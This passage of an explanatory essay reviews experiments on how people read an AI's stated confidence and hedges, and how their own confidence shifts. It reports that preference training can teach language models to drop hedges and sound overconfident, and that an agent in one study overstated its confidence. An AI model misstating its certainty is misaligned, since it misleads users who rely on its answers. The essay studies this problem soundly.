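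Experiments with feedback are a fairer test, and people did better in them. They learned to discount an AI that was badly overconfident, for example, when they saw the outcome of every trial. They also adjusted in a version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game in which Marvin gave five confident wrong answers early on. Players relied on 81% of his confident answers in those rounds, compared with 94% when confident answers were always right. (They would have scored better by relying on all of them, since 66% were right and the game rewarded relying on anything above 50%.)

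People can adjust to how informative an AI's confidence is when it is very informative or very misleading and they get immediate feedback. Without feedback, they mostly go by how sure the AI sounds. Real systems fall between very informative and very misleading. None of the experiments described so far gave people two AIs that sounded sure equally often but had AUCs of, say, 0.65 and 0.85, and then measured whether people gave more weight to statements from the one with the higher AUC.

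### What users think a hedge means

If an AI usually sounds sure, its doubt is more informative than its confidence. The agent above omitted its statement of confidence before 10% of its successes and 40% of its failures. A missing statement therefore divides the odds of success by four, while a statement of confidence multiplies them by 1.5. A user who treats these statements as evidence should react more strongly when one is missing than when one is present.

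People react to doubt, and most explain it with a reason that would justify it. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. A majority, 102, thought it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found no answer, found conflicting or unreliable ones, or not understood what it found. Ten thought the question itself was hard. Five thought the hedge was there to make users check. Three thought developers had programmed the system to hedge, and one of them suggested that a message appeared when some certainty variable fell below a set level.

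A few more cynical participants thought the system hedged to seem human and thoughtful, to protect its credibility, to avoid responsibility for errors, or because its developers had restricted medical advice. Hedges added for these reasons could appear as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so anyone who explains them this way has good reason to ignore them. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the cynics were in one sense closer to the truth than most participants, who treated the hedges as evidence about the answers.

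On a five-point scale, participants' confidence in the AI's answer fell from 3.88 to 3.44 when it included a first-person hedge, and from 3.95 to 3.65 when it included an impersonal one. One participant also described taking confidence as a sign of correctness: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

People rely less on an answer when the AI expresses doubt, but it is harder to say whether they reduce their reliance by the right amount. The average rating for a hedged answer was still above the midpoint of the scale, even though the hedge said "I'm not sure".

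### What a system loses by hedging

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. Participants who saw them rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal ones. Their opinion of the system's ability and honesty did not detectably differ from that of participants who saw no hedges (3.86, compared with 3.90). One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers".

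People who saw first-person hedges were also right more often than those who saw none, even though they liked the system less. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they couldn't have known that the hedged version had helped them more. A company that asks users which of two chatbot versions they prefer could easily pick the worse one for the same reason.

The same preference can affect training. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. In the usual formula, if the reward model gives answers *A* and *B* the scores *r_A* and *r_B*, the predicted chance that a person prefers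 *A* is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If raters tend to reject hedged answers, the reward model learns to give hedges low scores, and the language model learns to leave them out. The system can therefore become overconfident without anyone intending it.

Zhou and colleagues found signs that training on human preferences discourages language models from hedging. In four datasets that developers had used to train an open-source reward model, 5.02% of the rejected texts contained hedges, compared with 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. The reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings such as "It's", 0.82 to expressions of certainty, and −1.86 to hedges. Older OpenAI and Meta models that had not been trained on human preferences produced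 more hedges than expressions of certainty, while versions that had been generally did the opposite.

Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the texts raters rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). Raters preferred plain statements to expressions of either certainty or uncertainty. But users read plain statements as confident, so a model that learns to write plainly will still sound sure.

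The raters' bias is small, and it may not be against hedging itself. Models may hedge more on questions they answer less well, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were wrong or vague. The reward model would learn to penalise hedges in either case. Its penalty looks much larger than the raters' preference. By the formula above, a score gap of 5.89 between a plain statement and a hedge means a 99.7% chance that people prefer the plain statement. However, the answers in that test broke off before naming a city, so the scores may be a poor guide to how complete answers would score. All of the models and datasets date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may since have changed how they reward hedging.

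### Whether checking moves or falls

Kim and colleagues' figures show no sign that hedging some answers leads people to search less on the others by making them look safer than they are. Participants who saw some hedged answers said they had searched the internet for 23.0% of the unhedged ones when the hedges were in the first person and 19.2% when they were impersonal, compared with 19.1% for participants who saw no hedges. Both groups that saw hedges reported searching more often on hedged answers, significantly so with first-person hedges. Thirteen participants wrote that the system's uncertainty had led them to do their own search, and 11 that it had led them to the links in the answer.

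According to these reports, hedges pass the checking test, because people checked hedged answers more without checking other answers less. But in the recorded clicks, people in the first-person group clicked a link less often on hedged answers (an estimated 9.9%) than on unhedged ones (14.3%), though the difference was not significant. The hedges were also random, so extra checks on hedged answers were no more likely to be checks of wrong answers than checks on unhedged ones.

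Numerical scores have done worse at getting people to check answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a single score per answer had no detectable effect on checking, and a display with a score for each step reduced checking, possibly because of the arguments it contained. No study has yet tested how hedges that do pick out wrong answers affect checking when looking something up takes effort.

### The AI's confidence and the user's own

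An AI's confidence may also affect how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 270 people who guessed incomes from census data, much as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its questions and stated an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants gave their own prediction and their confidence in it before they saw the AI's, so any change in their confidence reflected how they felt about their unaided judgment.

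The researchers measured the distance between each person's average self-confidence and the AI's 80.4%. It shrank by 0.42 standard deviations while people worked with the AI, and when they worked alone again, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The shift appeared whether the AI acted as an adviser, as a partner whose answer counted when it was more confident, or as a decision-maker that participants only watched. Among the half of participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant in the last stage. The experiment was designed to take about half an hour, so the researchers could only measure whether the shift lasted for minutes.

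Participants' accuracy did not change. They were right about 64% of the time without help, and most were already overconfident. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's made their calibration worse. The shift helped the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI and, up to a point, the 44 who were underconfident.

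Li and colleagues think that people imitated the AI's confidence, as members of human groups do with one another. That is plausible, but no group answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice alone could have made people more confident. The experiment also used only one level of AI confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgment of their own competence, cites the experiment as showing that people who worked with a high-confidence AI kept their increased self-confidence. To show this, the experiment would have needed one comparison group that worked with a low-confidence AI and another that worked without AI.

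Agreement with the AI could also explain part of the shift. In the adviser groups, participants' first answers matched the AI's on at least 69% of questions. Suppose a participant assumed that the AI was right 80% of the time and that its mistakes were unrelated to hers. If her own accuracy is *a*, she would expect to agree with it on a share 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) of the questions. Setting this to 0.69 gives an *a* of 82%. Her real accuracy was probably nearer 64%, because people and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong. She would have overestimated her accuracy by giving too much weight to agreement as evidence of it, without copying the AI's percentage.

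Confidence borrowed from the AI may even make people follow it less, because someone who has become surer of her own answers has less reason to give them up. Among the 90 participants who received the AI's advice, those with worse calibration rejected more of its correct advice (a correlation of 0.34), accepted less of its wrong advice (−0.23) and had less accurate final answers (−0.22). These are correlations between people, however, and the same pattern would appear if some participants were already overconfident before they used the AI.

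People in the adviser groups also stated their confidence in the final answer, after seeing the AI's. On average this was 3.0 points from the AI's average confidence, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. The AI's confidence was useful evidence here, because the final answer matched the AI's on 88% of questions and the AI was right 80% of the time, so confidence of about 80% was reasonable. But people were wrong to carry some of that confidence over to answers the AI had no part in.

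An AI's expressed doubt also seems to make users less sure of their own answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence in their final answer fell from 4.42 to 4.26 out of 5 when the AI used a first-person hedge, although they were right about equally often. The percentages in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* had a similar effect. So people's confidence in their answers can rise or fall with how sure the AI sounds.

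The self-confidence test fails by a larger margin when people who had an AI are compared with people who had none. Copilot's unhedged answers lowered people's accuracy by about 10 points, but these people were no less confident in their own answers, rating their confidence at 4.30, compared with 4.22 for people without an AI.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found something similar with a more open-ended task. People planned events such as a camping trip or a work retreat, with the option of using advice from GPT-4. The researchers deliberately removed a key step from the advice. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive advice became more confident in both themselves and the AI. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed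 key information. This experiment compared advice with no advice, so it can't show what a statement of confidence would add. A fluent, detailed answer may be reassuring enough without one, just as longer explanations reassured people who judged answers to exam questions.

### Why confidence persuades

Psychologists have offered two main explanations of why people believe confident advisers. In one, listeners treat confidence as a cue to knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) call this the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. The students in their experiments preferred the overconfident financial adviser and thought that adviser knew more. In the last experiment, confidence also affected how many correct forecasts they thought an adviser had made. This is a problem for the informativeness test, because a user can't learn from an AI's record if its confidence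 changes how she remembers that record.

The other explanation, proposed in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud et al., 2017), is that speakers who express confidence commit themselves to what they say and accept a penalty if it proves wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe them. In the experiments, participants who received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender tended to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident sender more. They also lost more trust in a sender they had followed for being confident than in one they had followed for being competent.

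For an AI, it is unclear who would pay this cost. A doctor who is certain and wrong may lose patients or face a lawsuit. A language model has no income or career to protect, and it may not retain any record of the conversation in which it was wrong. The company behind it can lose customers, but only if they notice the error, and hedging can put customers off as well. Suppose an answer has a chance *e* of being wrong, users notice a share *n* of errors, each confident error they notice costs the company *L*, and each hedge costs it *H*. If a hedge avoids the first loss entirely, hedging pays the company when

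$$e\,n\,L>H,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad e>\frac{H}{n\,L}$$

If a noticed error costs a company 50 times as much as a hedge and users notice every error, the company should want its AI to hedge whenever the chance of error is above 2%. If users notice one error in ten, the threshold rises to 20%. So a company has less reason to make its AI's confidence accurate when users rarely check answers. The Confidence Game showed that even an agent that directly loses business when it fails may overstate its confidence.

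An AI's confidence can still be good evidence without any such commitment. Thermometer readings, for example, are useful because they vary with the temperature. Likewise, a user should base her trust in an AI's confidence on whether it has been higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If she trusts it because a person who sounded that sure would have something at stake, she may be relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist. The experiments above did not vary what the AI or its developer stood to lose, so they can't show how many people reason this way.

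Neither explanation means that people dislike uncertainty itself. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. However, according to Chicago Booth's summary, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

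The results for the medical hedges fit the distinction between an unsure adviser and an uncertain event. "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system, while "It's not clear" did not. A developer might therefore avoid much of this reluctance by giving a probability or describing the evidence as unclear. Nobody can know next week's football score, so a probability may be the best possible advice. But when a medical question has a settled answer, the doubt is the AI's own, and calling the evidence unclear would mislead the user about the source of that doubt.

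Expressing uncertainty can make advice more persuasive. In all but one of a later set of studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were at least somewhat more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If the range is accurate, the extra reliance may be justified. But an AI could add a range to every estimate without becoming more accurate, and users who relied on it more for that reason would be treating the range as reassurance rather than evidence.

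*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones, except when other cues suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. Forecasters could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. Such variation is necessary for discrimination but doesn't guarantee it, since an AI whose confidence varied at random could make the same impression with an AUC of 0.5.
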